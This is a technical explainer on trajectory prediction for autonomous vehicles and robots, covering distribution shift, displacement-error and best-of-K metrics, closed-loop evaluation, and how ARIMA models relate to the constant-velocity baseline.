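# ARIMA models, support vector machines, recurrent networks and LSTMs as trajectory predictors, and their errors under distribution shift

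## What a trajectory predictor does and how its conditions change

Trajectory prediction means estimating where a moving object will be over the next few seconds from where it has been over the last few. A self-driving car needs these estimates for the pedestrians, cyclists and cars around it, and a mobile robot needs them for the people whose paths it crosses. Here, *agent* means the road user or object whose path is being predicted, not the vehicle or robot making the prediction.

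Four families of predictor appear often in work on the safety of these systems. ARIMA models forecast a series as a weighted sum of its own recent values and recent forecast errors. Support vector machines (SVMs) fit a function to example tracks and build it from a subset of those examples. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) process positions one at a time and keep a memory of earlier ones. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) are RNNs with gates that control what the memory keeps. All four get their parameters from recorded motion, so their accuracy depends heavily on whether the people on the street move like the people in the recordings.

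### From sensors to a planned path

Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards a crossing as a self-driving car approaches. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) calls the most common arrangement detect-track-predict. A detector first locates the pedestrian in each frame of camera, radar or lidar (laser ranging) data. A tracker then links the detections from successive frames into one track. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which estimates the object's next position and corrects that estimate with the next measurement, so the track continues even if a detection is missed. The predictor takes the track and outputs future positions, and the planner discards any path that would bring the car too close to them.

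Errors at each stage of this chain affect the next. A poor detection distorts the track, which makes the forecast less accurate. A "ghost" track, one that matches no real object, can make the planner avoid a pedestrian who isn't there. Some newer systems combine detection and prediction in a single network to avoid passing tracks between separate stages. A car can also receive positions by radio from other road users. Most predictors learn from much cleaner tracks than a car produces on the road. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) notes that the large driving datasets rely on extensive offline processing to reduce detection and tracking errors.

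*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that plans with trajectory forecasts. At every step, the controller senses the positions of the robot and the agents and gets a new forecast. It then computes a sequence of steering and acceleration commands that keeps the robot a safe distance from every forecast position, plus a margin for forecast error. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets this margin from the predictor's past errors. The controller carries out only the first command, then repeats the process. In a simulated intersection with four pedestrians, it did this twice a second and planned five seconds ahead.

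Replanning makes some forecast errors less harmful, since a bad forecast for five seconds from now can be revised several times before then. In another of their simulations, a mobile robot among three pedestrians, the average cost of the robot's path (a score that penalises high speeds) was 367.1 with replanning and 414 when the robot kept its initial plan. But the car still acts on each forecast until the next one comes, and braking takes time. Replanning also helps little when every revised forecast is wrong in the same direction.

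### What goes in and what comes out

The agent's position at step t is p(t), a pair of ground coordinates. The *observation window* is the sequence of past positions the predictor receives, ending with p(t). The *prediction horizon* is how far ahead it forecasts. The predictor outputs the forecast positions p̂(t+1), p̂(t+2) and so on up to the horizon. Many predictors also take inputs such as a road map or the tracks of neighbouring agents, but past positions are enough to state the problem.

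In pedestrian research, models commonly observe 8 positions at intervals of 0.4 s and predict the next 12, which amounts to 3.2 s of observation and 4.8 s of forecast. Driving datasets sample positions more often. In Argoverse 2, a collection of about 250,000 urban scenarios from six US cities, models receive 50 positions over 5 s and predict 60 over the next 6 s. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the length of a step is also known.

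There are two ways to forecast many steps ahead. *Recursive forecasting* predicts one step, then feeds that prediction back in as an observation to predict the next. Lindemann and colleagues describe their RNN predictors this way. *Direct forecasting* produces every future position at once from the observed past. The recursive method needs only a one-step model and can run to any horizon, but errors in early predictions carry into later ones. With a fixed window of eight positions, the ninth and every later prediction rests on eight earlier predictions and no observations. Direct forecasting doesn't feed predictions back in, but its forecasts have a fixed length and the model must learn the distant steps separately from the near ones.

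A predictor can receive either absolute positions or *displacements*, the differences p(t) − p(t−1) between successive positions. Two people walking north at the same pace on opposite sides of a city have different coordinates but identical displacements, so a model that works on displacements can apply what it learned on one street to another. The time step has to stay the same, because moving 1.6 m is a brisk walk if it takes one second but a run if it takes 0.4 s.

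A neural network given only positions may not learn to compute displacements, even though this only requires subtraction. In *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026) trained a small LSTM on Argoverse 2 to forecast all 60 positions directly. Their coordinates were already relative to the agent's last position and heading. In a short trial run with positions as the only input, the forecasts still missed by 12.3 m on average, while extending the agent's current motion missed by 4.3 m. The network had not learned to use the agent's velocity. They then added displacements to the input, and the final network's error on the test set was 3.11 m. They also changed how they scaled the inputs and when training could stop, so the displacements may not account for all of the improvement.

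### The constant-velocity baseline

The rule that beat the positions-only network is the *constant-velocity model*. It repeats the last observed displacement at every future step:

p̂(t+k) = p(t) + k · [p(t) − p(t−1)], for k = 1, 2, … up to the horizon.

A constant-velocity model has no parameters to fit and uses only the last two positions. If a pedestrian moved 0.5 m during the last 0.4 s, the model places them 0.5 m ahead at the first step and 6 m ahead at the twelfth. It cannot predict a change in speed or direction, so if a car has just begun to brake for a red light, the model forecasts that it will keep its present speed for the full six seconds.

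Constant velocity is a stronger baseline than it looks, at least for pedestrians. With ten observations a second, Gadzhiev and Morochko's LSTM had a 30% lower average error than constant velocity on vehicles, but about 8% higher on pedestrians. The pedestrian result is weaker evidence against learned pedestrian models than it may seem, because they trained one network on all road users without labelling them by type. Vehicles also made up 92% of the test scenarios, so pedestrian errors would have carried little weight in training.

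Small choices in the baseline can matter as much as the choice of network. When Gadzhiev and Morochko estimated velocity from the whole 5 s history instead of the last two points, the average error on vehicles in their validation data rose from 4.65 m to 8.35 m. Both versions are called "constant velocity", but a learned predictor looks far better when compared with the whole-history version. A more complex formula does not necessarily reduce the error. On the test set, a constant-acceleration model, which also assumes that the latest change of speed continues, had an average error of 10.24 m, compared with 4.40 m for constant velocity. At ten observations a second, an error of a few centimetres in the recorded positions causes a large error in the estimated acceleration, and its effect on the forecast grows with the square of the time ahead.

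### Three ways the conditions change

A learned predictor relies on the future resembling its training data. Under *distribution shift*, the distribution of trajectories met in deployment differs from the one used to train the predictor or to measure its errors beforehand. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023), a paper on checking robots against formal requirements while they run, lists weather, traffic and the gap between a simulator and the real world as causes. The change can be small. In the paper's robot-arm experiment, the area in which a box could start moved by one centimetre in each of two directions.

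It helps to split the distribution into two factors:

P(past, future) = P(past) × P(future given past).

**The inputs change.** In covariate shift, P(past) changes while the relationship between past and future stays the same. Suppose a predictor is trained on shoppers in a pedestrian zone and then used outside a railway station, where people walk faster. The station crowd may follow the same regularities, with each person roughly keeping their pace and direction. But the training data only show those regularities at the shoppers' speeds, and outside that range the predictor's output depends on the shape of the fitted function. A constant-velocity model has no fitted function, so it avoids this problem.

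**The link from past to future changes.** A town introduces a rule that drivers must give way to anyone approaching a crossing. Before the rule, a pedestrian who approached the kerb at 1.3 m/s usually slowed down and waited. Afterwards, she walks straight on. Her observation window is the same in both cases, so the change can't be detected from the input, only by comparing the forecasts with her true positions once those are known.

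**Agents change because the robot acts differently.** Suppose engineers recorded their data from a car that stopped well short of every crossing, and a software update then makes the car creep forward. Some pedestrians who would have crossed now step back. This could count as a changed link, since the same past now leads to a different future, but the cause is the robot's own behaviour, and recordings made before the update cannot contain the response to it. Lindemann and colleagues assume in their safety proof that the robot's actions do not change the distribution of agent trajectories. They consider this approximately true of a car that drives conservatively, but say it can fail when a robot gets too close to a pedestrian. The problem is also circular, because a planner that adopts wider margins to allow for forecast errors drives differently too, and people may respond to that as well.

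Real shifts are rarely so neatly separated. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) divides about 45,000 driving scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset so that the test scenarios differ from the training scenarios in a chosen respect. One division tests on the scenes with the most background agents (road users with no bearing on what the recording car does), after deleting those agents. Another holds out the scenes that score highest for safety relevance to the car, and a third holds out unusual road layouts. In the paper's example of the third, the training set includes busy urban streets with many crossing roads, and the test set includes a fast, straight corridor. This changes the inputs, but drivers on such a road may also react differently after the same few seconds of motion, and the division by road layout cannot separate the two effects.

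### A runner among walkers

In a simple example, a predictor is trained on people walking at 0.8 to 1.8 m/s. It uses the pedestrian setting of 8 observed and 12 predicted positions at 0.4 s intervals. In deployment, it has to predict the path of a runner moving in a straight line at a steady 4 m/s, or 1.6 m every 0.4 s.

| Agent | Speed | Displacement per step | Distance across the 8 observed positions | Distance over the 12 predicted steps |
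|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest walker in training | 0.8 m/s | 0.32 m | 2.24 m | 3.84 m |
| Fastest walker in training | 1.8 m/s | 0.72 m | 5.04 m | 8.64 m |
| Runner | 4.0 m/s | 1.60 m | 11.20 m | 19.20 m |

If the runner's last observed position is set to zero, the predictor receives positions from −11.2 m to 0, and the true future continues to 19.2 m in twelve steps of 1.6 m. Every observed displacement is more than twice the largest in the training data. Because the runner's velocity stays the same, a constant-velocity model with exact measurements forecasts the path perfectly. Any error a fitted model makes here therefore comes from how it extrapolates what it learned at walking speeds.

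Only the inputs change in this case. It contains no measurement noise, no neighbours and no turning, all of which would make the runner harder to forecast for any method.

### Where the four families stand in 2026

In driving, the leading trajectory predictors are transformers rather than any of these four methods. A transformer is a neural network that relates all the observed positions and their surroundings to one another directly instead of passing a memory along step by step. *Mind the Noise* (2026) reports that transformers predict more accurately than RNN-based models and achieve the best results on the standard benchmarks. The four main models that Navarro and colleagues test are all transformers.

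In work on safety guarantees, Zhao and colleagues list RNNs, LSTMs, SVMs and ARIMA models as "commonly used trajectory predictors". The description fits LSTMs. Zhao and colleagues use them in their own experiments, as do Lindemann and colleagues, and *A prior information informed learning architecture for flying trajectory prediction* (2026) lists various recurrent models for flying balls, ships and road vehicles. However, most new designs are no longer recurrent. Of the fifty recurrent predictors in the survey tables of Abdel Madjid and colleagues, only three date from 2022 or later.

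These sources give little support for describing SVMs and ARIMA as trajectory predictors. For both methods, Zhao and colleagues cite general works on machine learning and time series, not driving studies. The survey by Abdel Madjid and colleagues has no category for either one, and its classical learning methods are Gaussian processes, hidden Markov models, dynamic Bayesian networks and Gaussian mixtures. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) mentions SVMs among earlier statistical approaches that relied on predefined categories of motion and did poorly in dense traffic.

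The gap between the two literatures exists partly because the methods of Lindemann and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues use only a predictor's errors. They work with essentially any predictor, so researchers have little reason to pick the most accurate one for an experiment. A small LSTM is also convenient. Gadzhiev and Morochko chose theirs because it trains on an ordinary processor and accepts input of any length, but they make clear that its errors are still too large for direct use in a motion planner.

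## How prediction errors are measured

Most accuracy figures for a trajectory predictor start from the *displacement error*, the straight-line distance between the predicted and the true position at one future step. For the k-th step it is

e(k) = ‖p̂(t+k) − p(t+k)‖.

A forecast has one such error for every step, and a test set may contain thousands of forecasts. There are many ways to combine these errors into one score, and which of two predictors looks better can depend on the method used.

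### Averages over steps and cases

*Average displacement error* (ADE) is the mean over all H steps of the prediction horizon. *Final displacement error* (FDE) is the error at the last step:

ADE = [e(1) + e(2) + … + e(H)] / H

FDE = e(H)

Researchers then average either score over the test cases. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey of traffic simulation, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) call such distance measures the most widely adopted. Two ADE figures are comparable only if they cover the same horizon. For example, if a predictor's error grows by 0.1 m per step, its FDE over twelve steps is 1.2 m and its ADE is 0.65 m, but its ADE over six steps is only 0.35 m.

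The *root mean square error* (RMSE) gives large errors more weight by squaring them before averaging. At step k, over N test cases,

RMSE(k) = √( [e₁(k)² + e₂(k)² + … + e_N(k)²] / N ).

Reporting errors separately for each horizon reveals differences between predictors that a single short-range figure would miss. *A Novel Deep Neural Network for Trajectory Prediction in Automated Vehicles* (Alipour Sormoli, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) lists the errors of six predictors on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Three of the six have the same error one second ahead, 0.19 m, but at five seconds their errors are 1.19, 1.66 and 2.96 m.

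The *mean absolute error* (MAE) adds up the errors in the two coordinates instead of taking the straight-line distance:

MAE = average over all cases and steps of |x̂ − x| + |ŷ − y|.

*Trajectory Prediction for Vehicle Conflict Identification at Intersections* (Abdelraouf, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2022) trained an LSTM with a mean absolute error (MAE) that adds the errors along the two map axes. If a forecast is 3 m too far east and 4 m too far north, the displacement error is 5 m but this MAE is 7 m. Rotating the map also changes this MAE but not the displacement error.

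None of these scores tells the direction of the miss. To recover it, take the direction u in which the agent is heading when the forecast is made, and the direction n at right angles to it:

longitudinal error = (p̂ − p) · u

lateral error = (p̂ − p) · n

The direction of a prediction error matters as well as its size. A forecast that places a car 2 m too far along its lane has it reaching the right place slightly too early, but a 2 m sideways error may place it in the wrong lane. *ChairNav* (2026), a paper on a self-driving wheelchair, reports lateral ADE separately because sideways position determines whether the chair stays on the pavement. That score concerns the wheelchair's own path, but the same reasoning applies to forecasts of cars in lanes. For a pedestrian crossing in front of a car, errors along her path matter more because they affect whether she is predicted to still be in the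 lane when the car arrives.

An average error also depends on which cases are included. In the intersection recording that Abdelraouf and colleagues used, 73% of the vehicle positions belonged to stationary vehicles, many of them waiting at red lights. They removed these positions because a network could otherwise score well by predicting that nothing moves. The Argoverse 2 dataset goes further, as its scenarios were deliberately selected for unusual motion. The average error on either dataset is therefore not a measure of the error over ordinary driving.

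### Several guesses for one agent

A car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, so many predictors output K different trajectories. The usual *best-of-K* scores keep only the one closest to what happened:

minADE = the lowest ADE among the K guesses

minFDE = the lowest FDE among the K guesses

Common values of K are 1, 5, 6 and 10, and some older pedestrian benchmarks allow 20. *Miss rate* is the fraction of cases in which none of the guesses ends close enough to the true final position. *Argoverse 2* (2023), which introduced the dataset of the same name, sets the limit at 2 m. Other datasets have different rules, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Motion Prediction with Variational Bayesian Mixture* (2024) notes that the definition for INTERACTION, another driving dataset, is significantly different.

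A predictor can improve its best-of-K score by spreading its guesses. Suppose a pedestrian standing at the kerb waits in 90 of 100 cases, and in the other 10 crosses and ends up 6 m away. One predictor puts all three of its guesses at the kerb, while another puts them at 0, 3 and 6 m, whatever the pedestrian has been doing.

| | Three guesses at the kerb | Guesses at 0, 3 and 6 m |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess when she waits | 0 m | 0 m |
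| Best guess when she crosses | 6 m | 0 m |
| minFDE over 100 cases | 0.6 m | 0 m |
| Average final error of all guesses | 0.6 m | 3 m |

The second predictor has a perfect minFDE even though it ignores its input. Its middle guess, which leaves the pedestrian standing in the road, is always wrong, but minFDE counts only the closest guess. A planner has to act before anyone knows which guess is right, and if it keeps clear of all three, it will stop for her in all 100 cases. The first predictor is still more dangerous for her because it misses every crossing. The second covers both outcomes but doesn't give the planner their probabilities.

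The same problem affects training. Thiede and Brahma (2019) prove in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* that a model scored only on its closest guess during training learns approximately the square root of the true probability density. If one place is nine times as likely as another, the model assigns it about three times the probability, so it predicts unlikely places too often.

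Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad measured the effect of K on real data in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*. They ran four learned pedestrian predictors on over four hours of replayed sensor recordings from a self-driving car in Tartu, Estonia. With one guess each, the learned models had average errors between 1.75 and 2.59 m, all higher than the 1.61 m of constant velocity. With ten guesses, the error of one model, GATraj, fell from 1.87 to 0.92 m. Comparing that 0.92 m with constant velocity's 1.61 m would be unfair, because constant velocity makes only one guess.

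One remedy is to average the error over all the guesses. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) averages over 20 guesses because nobody can pick the best one while the true future is unknown. But an average also penalises a predictor for including a future that was possible but didn't happen, as the kerb example shows.

Another remedy is to score the probabilities as well. The *Brier-weighted final error* adds a penalty that depends on p, the probability the predictor gave to its best guess:

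Brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)².

*Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention* (2024) reports that this score determines the official ranking on Argoverse 2. In the kerb example, the spread-out predictor's penalty is 0.44 if it gives its three guesses equal probabilities, but averages only 0.09 if it gives 0.9 to waiting and 0.1 to crossing. Since the penalty can never exceed 1, it affects the score a great deal when minFDE is around one metre and very little when it is ten.

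The penalty can also show that a model's probabilities are useless. Navarro and colleagues found that it adds 0.69 to the error of AutoBot, a small transformer that makes six guesses. Six equal probabilities would give (1 − 1/6)² = 0.69, so AutoBot's probabilities apparently did not indicate which guess was most likely.

Some predictors output a full probability distribution over positions. For these, *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is −ln q, where q is the probability density the predictor gave to the true position. If the distribution is a circular bell curve with standard deviation σ around the forecast,

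NLL = ln(2πσ²) + e² / (2σ²).

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) is better. For an error of 2 m, a predictor with σ = 0.5 m scores 8.45, while one with σ = 2 m scores 3.72. For an error of 0.2 m, the predictor with the smaller σ does better, scoring 0.53 against 3.23. NLL thus penalises a σ that is too small or too large for the error, but a few large errors with a small σ can dominate the average.

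### Collision rate

*Collision rate* has several meanings. Navarro and colleagues count the cases in which a forecast path comes within 0.25 m of another agent's recorded path, which tests whether the forecast is plausible. Rahmani and colleagues define it as the fraction of simulated driving runs with a collision.

Collision rate and displacement error can rank forecasting models differently. When Navarro and colleagues divided their scenarios at random, a transformer called Wayformer had a minADE of 0.89 m, compared with 3.69 m for a simple network whose inputs included neither the map nor other agents. But Wayformer had the higher collision rate, 6.1% compared with 4.6%.

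The result also depends on whether the check includes vehicle size. Abdelraouf and colleagues compared checks between vehicle centres with checks between full outlines, and found that the centre-based checks often missed dangerous encounters or understated their severity.

### Why safety margins depend on the largest errors

Suppose predictor A errs by 1 m in all 100 test cases, while predictor B errs by 0.5 m in 95 cases and by 8 m in the other 5.

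| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 1 m | 0.875 m |
| RMSE | 1 m | 1.85 m |
| Cases with an error above 2 m | 0% | 5% |
| 95th smallest error | 1 m | 0.5 m |
| 96th smallest error | 1 m | 8 m |

B has the lower mean error, but a planner that keeps a fixed distance from every forecast position must base that distance on how large the error can get. A margin of 1 m is enough in every case with A, while B needs only 0.5 m for 95 cases but 8 m, more than the width of two traffic lanes, to cover one more. Conformal prediction ranks the errors and sets its margin from one of them.

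RMSE reflects B's failures, but it isn't a usable margin, because a margin of 1.85 m would fail in the same five cases as one of 0.5 m. Differences between the top benchmark entries are even less informative about rare failures. Abdel Madjid and colleagues report that the two best entries on Waymo's forecasting benchmark differ by 0.01 in minADE, and warn that failures in specific edge cases can still have severe consequences.

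### Recorded traffic does not react

All the offline scores compare a forecast with a recording in which the other agents responded to what the recording car did. Suppose the car stopped and a pedestrian crossed in front of it. With a different predictor, the planner might have kept the car moving, and the pedestrian would probably have waited. The score would still compare that predictor's forecast with the recorded crossing. A *closed-loop* test avoids this problem by letting the predictor and planner control a simulated car while the other agents respond.

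Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of test in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* They trained their predictors on about 48,000 scenarios from the traffic simulator SUMMIT and measured offline error on about 12,000 more. They then used eight of the predictors, including constant velocity and an LSTM, to supply forecasts to a car in the same simulator. With each predictor, the car drove 50 scenarios per experiment among simulated pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. The driving score combined safety (how often the car came within 1 m of another agent), average speed and smoothness. They ran the experiments with two planners, the simple RVO and the more sophisticated DESPOT, which allows for uncertainty.

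Offline ADE had no significant correlation with the driving score for either planner. With DESPOT, predictors with larger errors tended to drive better, but Tran and colleagues reject this trend as statistically unsupported. When they measured ADE during the closed-loop drives, it correlated much more closely with the driving score. By their calculation, the reactions missing from offline evaluation account for 77.0% of the mismatch with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT. These percentages are shares of a change in a correlation coefficient across only eight predictors, and they overlap with the shares of other causes. With RVO, for example, switching from ADE to minADE removed 70% of the same mismatch.

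Displacement scores don't include computing time, which also affected driving performance. With DESPOT and the simulator running in real time, constant velocity had a driving score of 0.753 and the LSTM 0.644. The LSTM needed 0.010 s per forecast, compared with 0.001 s for constant velocity, so the planner had less time to search for a good path when using the LSTM. When the simulator ran thirty times slower, the LSTM scored slightly higher, 0.766 to 0.761.

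A newer paper, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), similarly found no significant correlation between the offline distance error of a car's own planned path and its closed-loop driving score. It used published results for seven driving systems. The system with the smallest error, 0.73, had the second-worst driving score, 37.72 out of 100. The system with the highest driving score, 65.89, had an error of 0.92. Seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

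Offline tests can predict the driving score better if they measure more than distance. Across eight systems, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the driving score and an offline score that combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone and only 0.45 for avoiding collisions. Progress correlates more strongly partly because the driving score penalises cars for going too slowly. They also cite work by a Waymo team in which offline loss predicted closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not across different families.

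In closed-loop simulation, an agent can depart from the recording, so its ADE against the recorded path no longer measures prediction accuracy. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) treats this distance as a measure of similarity to the human driver. Tran and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each forecast with the paths the agents then take in the simulation. Zabolotnii and colleagues adopted their method of rescoring as new positions arrive, but applied it to replayed recordings, where pedestrians can't react to the car.

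### Measuring the effect of a shift

Suppose two predictors are tested in a new city. The strong one's average displacement error (ADE) rises from 1.0 to 1.5 m, and the weak one's from 4.0 to 4.4 m. The strong predictor's error grew by 50% and the weak one's by only 10%, but the weak predictor was already inaccurate, and the strong one is still almost three times as accurate. For a planner choosing between them in the new city, the absolute error matters more than the relative increase.

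A rise in absolute error may mean that the predictor fits the new city poorly, or that the new city is harder to predict. Testing a simple baseline on the same scenes helps to separate the two explanations. If the error of a constant-velocity baseline rises from 2.0 to 3.0 m while the strong predictor's rises from 1.0 to 1.5 m, the predictor's error is half the baseline's in both cities, which suggests that the new scenes are harder. If the baseline's error stays at 2.0 m, the predictor has lost part of its advantage, and a poor fit to the new city is the more likely cause.

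Navarro and colleagues use both kinds of comparison. For each error measure, they divide a reference error by the predictor's error, so a value above 1 means the predictor had the smaller error. The reference for *quality* is the simple network without map or neighbours, and the reference for *stability* is the same model trained and tested on a random division of the data. They then take the geometric mean of the values for familiar and unfamiliar scenes, and average over the error measures. The two scores ranked their models in nearly opposite orders, so a claim that one model is "more robust" means little unless it specifies the reference. The geometric mean can also conceal poor performance on unfamiliar scenes. A predictor with half the simple network's error on familiar scenes and twice its error on unfamiliar ones gets √(2 × 0.5) = 1, the same as the simple network.

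Constant velocity is hard to use as a baseline when its error is very large or zero. Navarro and colleagues decided against using it because its errors are so large that differences between better models become hard to see. *Argoverse 2* reports an ADE of 7.75 m for it on vehicles and attributes this to the dataset's bias toward unusual motion. The method of estimating velocity may also contribute, as it did in Gadzhiev and Morochko's tests. For the steady runner among walkers, constant velocity has zero error, so other models' errors cannot be expressed as a ratio to it.

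All of these comparisons can use a high percentile of the errors instead of the mean, and the choice matters a lot for safety. Suppose the hard cases for predictor B rise from 5 in 100 to 15 in 100, while its error on each kind of case stays the same. Its mean error nearly doubles, from 0.875 to 1.625 m. The 90th smallest of its 100 errors rises from 0.5 to 8 m, so a planner needs a margin sixteen times as wide to cover 90% of cases.

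## ARIMA models

The constant-velocity model belongs to a family of forecasting methods called ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average. In the 1970s the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins developed systematic ways of applying these models to business and economic data, as Nau (2014) recounts in *Introduction to ARIMA models*. A basic ARIMA model forecasts a series of numbers only from its own past. For an agent's track, the series is one coordinate of its position, x(t), so the model has no information about the road, the kerb or other people.

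### The three parts

Suppose a pedestrian's x coordinate, observed every 0.4 s, is 0, 0.52, 1.03, 1.56, 2.08, 2.58, 3.11 and 3.62 m.

*Differencing* replaces each value with its change since the previous one. Here the changes are displacements of 0.52, 0.51, 0.53, 0.52, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.51 m. The positions keep increasing, but the displacements stay close to 0.52 m. Differencing again gives changes in displacement of −0.01, 0.02, −0.01, −0.02, 0.03 and −0.02 m. Nau describes this second difference as a measure of local "acceleration". Differencing is meant to produce a *stationary* series, whose average, spread and correlations stay the same over time. The rest of the model uses fixed weights, which work poorly if the pattern they describe keeps changing.

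The *autoregressive* part forecasts the next value of the differenced series as a weighted sum of its recent values. If people who have just sped up tend to stay fast for a while, the weight on the latest displacement is positive.

The *moving-average* part adds a weighted sum of the model's recent forecast errors, which helps with noisy measurements. If one recorded position is 3 cm too far ahead, the pedestrian appears to speed up and then slow down. A model that uses its last error can cancel part of this false jump.

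If y is the differenced series, the forecast is

ŷ(t) = μ + φ₁y(t−1) + … + φₚy(t−p) − θ₁e(t−1) − … − θ_q e(t−q),

where μ is a constant, the φ and θ are weights, and e(t−1) = y(t−1) − ŷ(t−1) is the error of the previous forecast. The name ARIMA(p,d,q) gives the number of autoregressive terms, differences and moving-average terms. In this notation p is a count, not a position.

### Fitting the model to one coordinate

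Nau's *Notes on nonseasonal ARIMA models* gives a procedure for choosing the model's orders. The modeller differences the series until it has no trend, then examines its autocorrelations and partial autocorrelations. The autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between the series and itself k steps earlier. The partial autocorrelation is the part of that correlation that shorter lags don't explain. If the partial autocorrelations stop abruptly after lag k while the autocorrelations fade gradually, the model needs k autoregressive terms (p = k). If the pattern is reversed, it needs k moving-average terms (q = k). The modeller then fits the model and checks that its errors show no pattern. Usually p + q is at most 3.

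If an ARIMA model has only autoregressive terms, fitting it is an ordinary regression of each value on the ones before it. Moving-average terms are harder to fit because they use past errors, which depend on the weights. The software has to try a set of weights, compute the one-step errors, and adjust the weights repeatedly until the sum of squared errors stops falling.

The procedure gives no clear answer for the pedestrian above. Her seven displacements have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.59, and Nau advises against further differencing once this figure is zero or negative. But seven values of pure noise would produce a figure between about −0.74 and 0.74 in 95% of cases, so −0.59 may be chance. With the 50 positions of an Argoverse 2 track, the range would be about ±0.28. For tracks of eight positions, the modeller has to choose the orders from knowledge of how people move, or by comparing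 several models on many recorded tracks.

A fitted ARIMA model forecasts recursively. *Forecasting*, a chapter in Cryer's textbook on time series, gives the rule for replacing future values with the model's own forecasts and future errors with zero. The moving-average terms therefore drop out after q steps, and the autoregressive weights alone determine the rest of the forecast. The last step is to undo the differencing. With d = 1, the next position is x(t) plus the forecast displacement. With d = 2, it is 2x(t) − x(t−1) plus the forecast change in displacement.

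A position has two coordinates, and the simplest approach is to fit a separate model to each. The vector form forecasts both together, with matrices in place of single weights:

v(t+1) = A v(t) + noise,

where v is the pair of displacements and A is a 2 × 2 matrix. If A is a rotation by 5°, the model forecasts a steady turn of 5° per step. For someone walking 0.5 m per step along such a curve, a straight-line forecast is off by 3.3 m after twelve steps. However, A has four weights to estimate, and eight positions provide only six pairs of successive displacements. The curve may also not continue. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, describe a pedestrian who starts turning left and then turns back to the right.

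### Constant velocity is ARIMA(0,2,0)

An ARIMA(0,2,0) model differences twice and has no other terms. With the constant set to zero, it forecasts that the next change in displacement is zero, so

x̂(t+1) = 2x(t) − x(t−1).

Putting this forecast back in gives x̂(t+2) = 2x̂(t+1) − x(t) = 3x(t) − 2x(t−1), and after k steps

x̂(t+k) = x(t) + k · [x(t) − x(t−1)].

This is the constant-velocity forecast for one coordinate. The constant must be zero because, as Nau points out, a constant combined with two differences would make the forecast quadratic.

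Several other simple predictors are ARIMA models. ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant forecasts that the agent stays where it is. With a constant estimated from the observed track, it repeats the track's average displacement. The whole-history version of constant velocity uses the same idea, and it did much worse than the two-point version in Gadzhiev and Morochko's tests on vehicles. ARIMA(0,3,0) extends the latest acceleration. ARIMA(0,2,2) also forecasts a straight line, but its two moving-average terms smooth the estimate of position and speed. The plain constant-velocity model does no smoothing, and Schöller and colleagues note that this makes it sensitive to measurement noise.

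### How the forecast error grows

An ARIMA model also gives a formula for the expected size of its errors. In ARIMA(0,2,0), the displacement changes at each step by a random shock a, with mean zero and standard deviation σ:

x(t+1) − x(t) = x(t) − x(t−1) + a(t+1).

A shock changes the speed permanently, so it shifts every later position too. The shock at step 1 moves the position by a(t+1) at that step, by twice as much at step 2, and by h times as much at step h. The total error at step h is therefore

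h·a(t+1) + (h−1)·a(t+2) + … + 1·a(t+h).

If the shocks are independent, their variances add up:

Var(h) = σ²(1² + 2² + … + h²) = σ² h(h+1)(2h+1)/6.

The general formula in *Forecasting* gives the same result. The variance is σ² times a sum of squared weights, and for this model the weights are 1, 2, 3 and so on.

If σ is 0.05 m and each step lasts 0.4 s, the speed typically changes by about 0.125 m/s from one step to the next. At step 12 the sum of squares is 650, so the standard deviation is 0.05 × √650 ≈ 1.27 m. The table compares this with ARIMA(0,1,0) plus a known constant, in which a shock moves the agent once but leaves its later speed unchanged, so the variance is only hσ².

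| Step | Time ahead | Standard deviation, one difference | Standard deviation, two differences | 95% interval, two differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 s | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | ±0.10 m |
| 4 | 1.6 s | 0.10 m | 0.27 m | ±0.54 m |
| 8 | 3.2 s | 0.14 m | 0.71 m | ±1.40 m |
| 12 | 4.8 s | 0.17 m | 1.27 m | ±2.50 m |

The two models have the same uncertainty one step ahead, but at step 12 one model's standard deviation is more than seven times the other's. A good one-step fit is therefore weak evidence about how far off a model will be several seconds ahead. In Nau's example with a simulated sales series, three models with one or two differences had nearly identical one-step errors, but the model with two differences had much wider limits on its longer forecasts.

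### Level and regime

The runner among walkers differs from the training data in speed, and may also be in a part of the city that the data don't cover. Both are differences of *level*, and differencing removes them. Without differencing, a stationary model's forecasts move back towards the average of the data. In an industrial example in *Forecasting*, the last observed value is 67, the average is 74.3, and the forecast ten steps ahead has returned to that average. A stationary model of pedestrian positions would predict that everyone moves towards the average position in the recordings.

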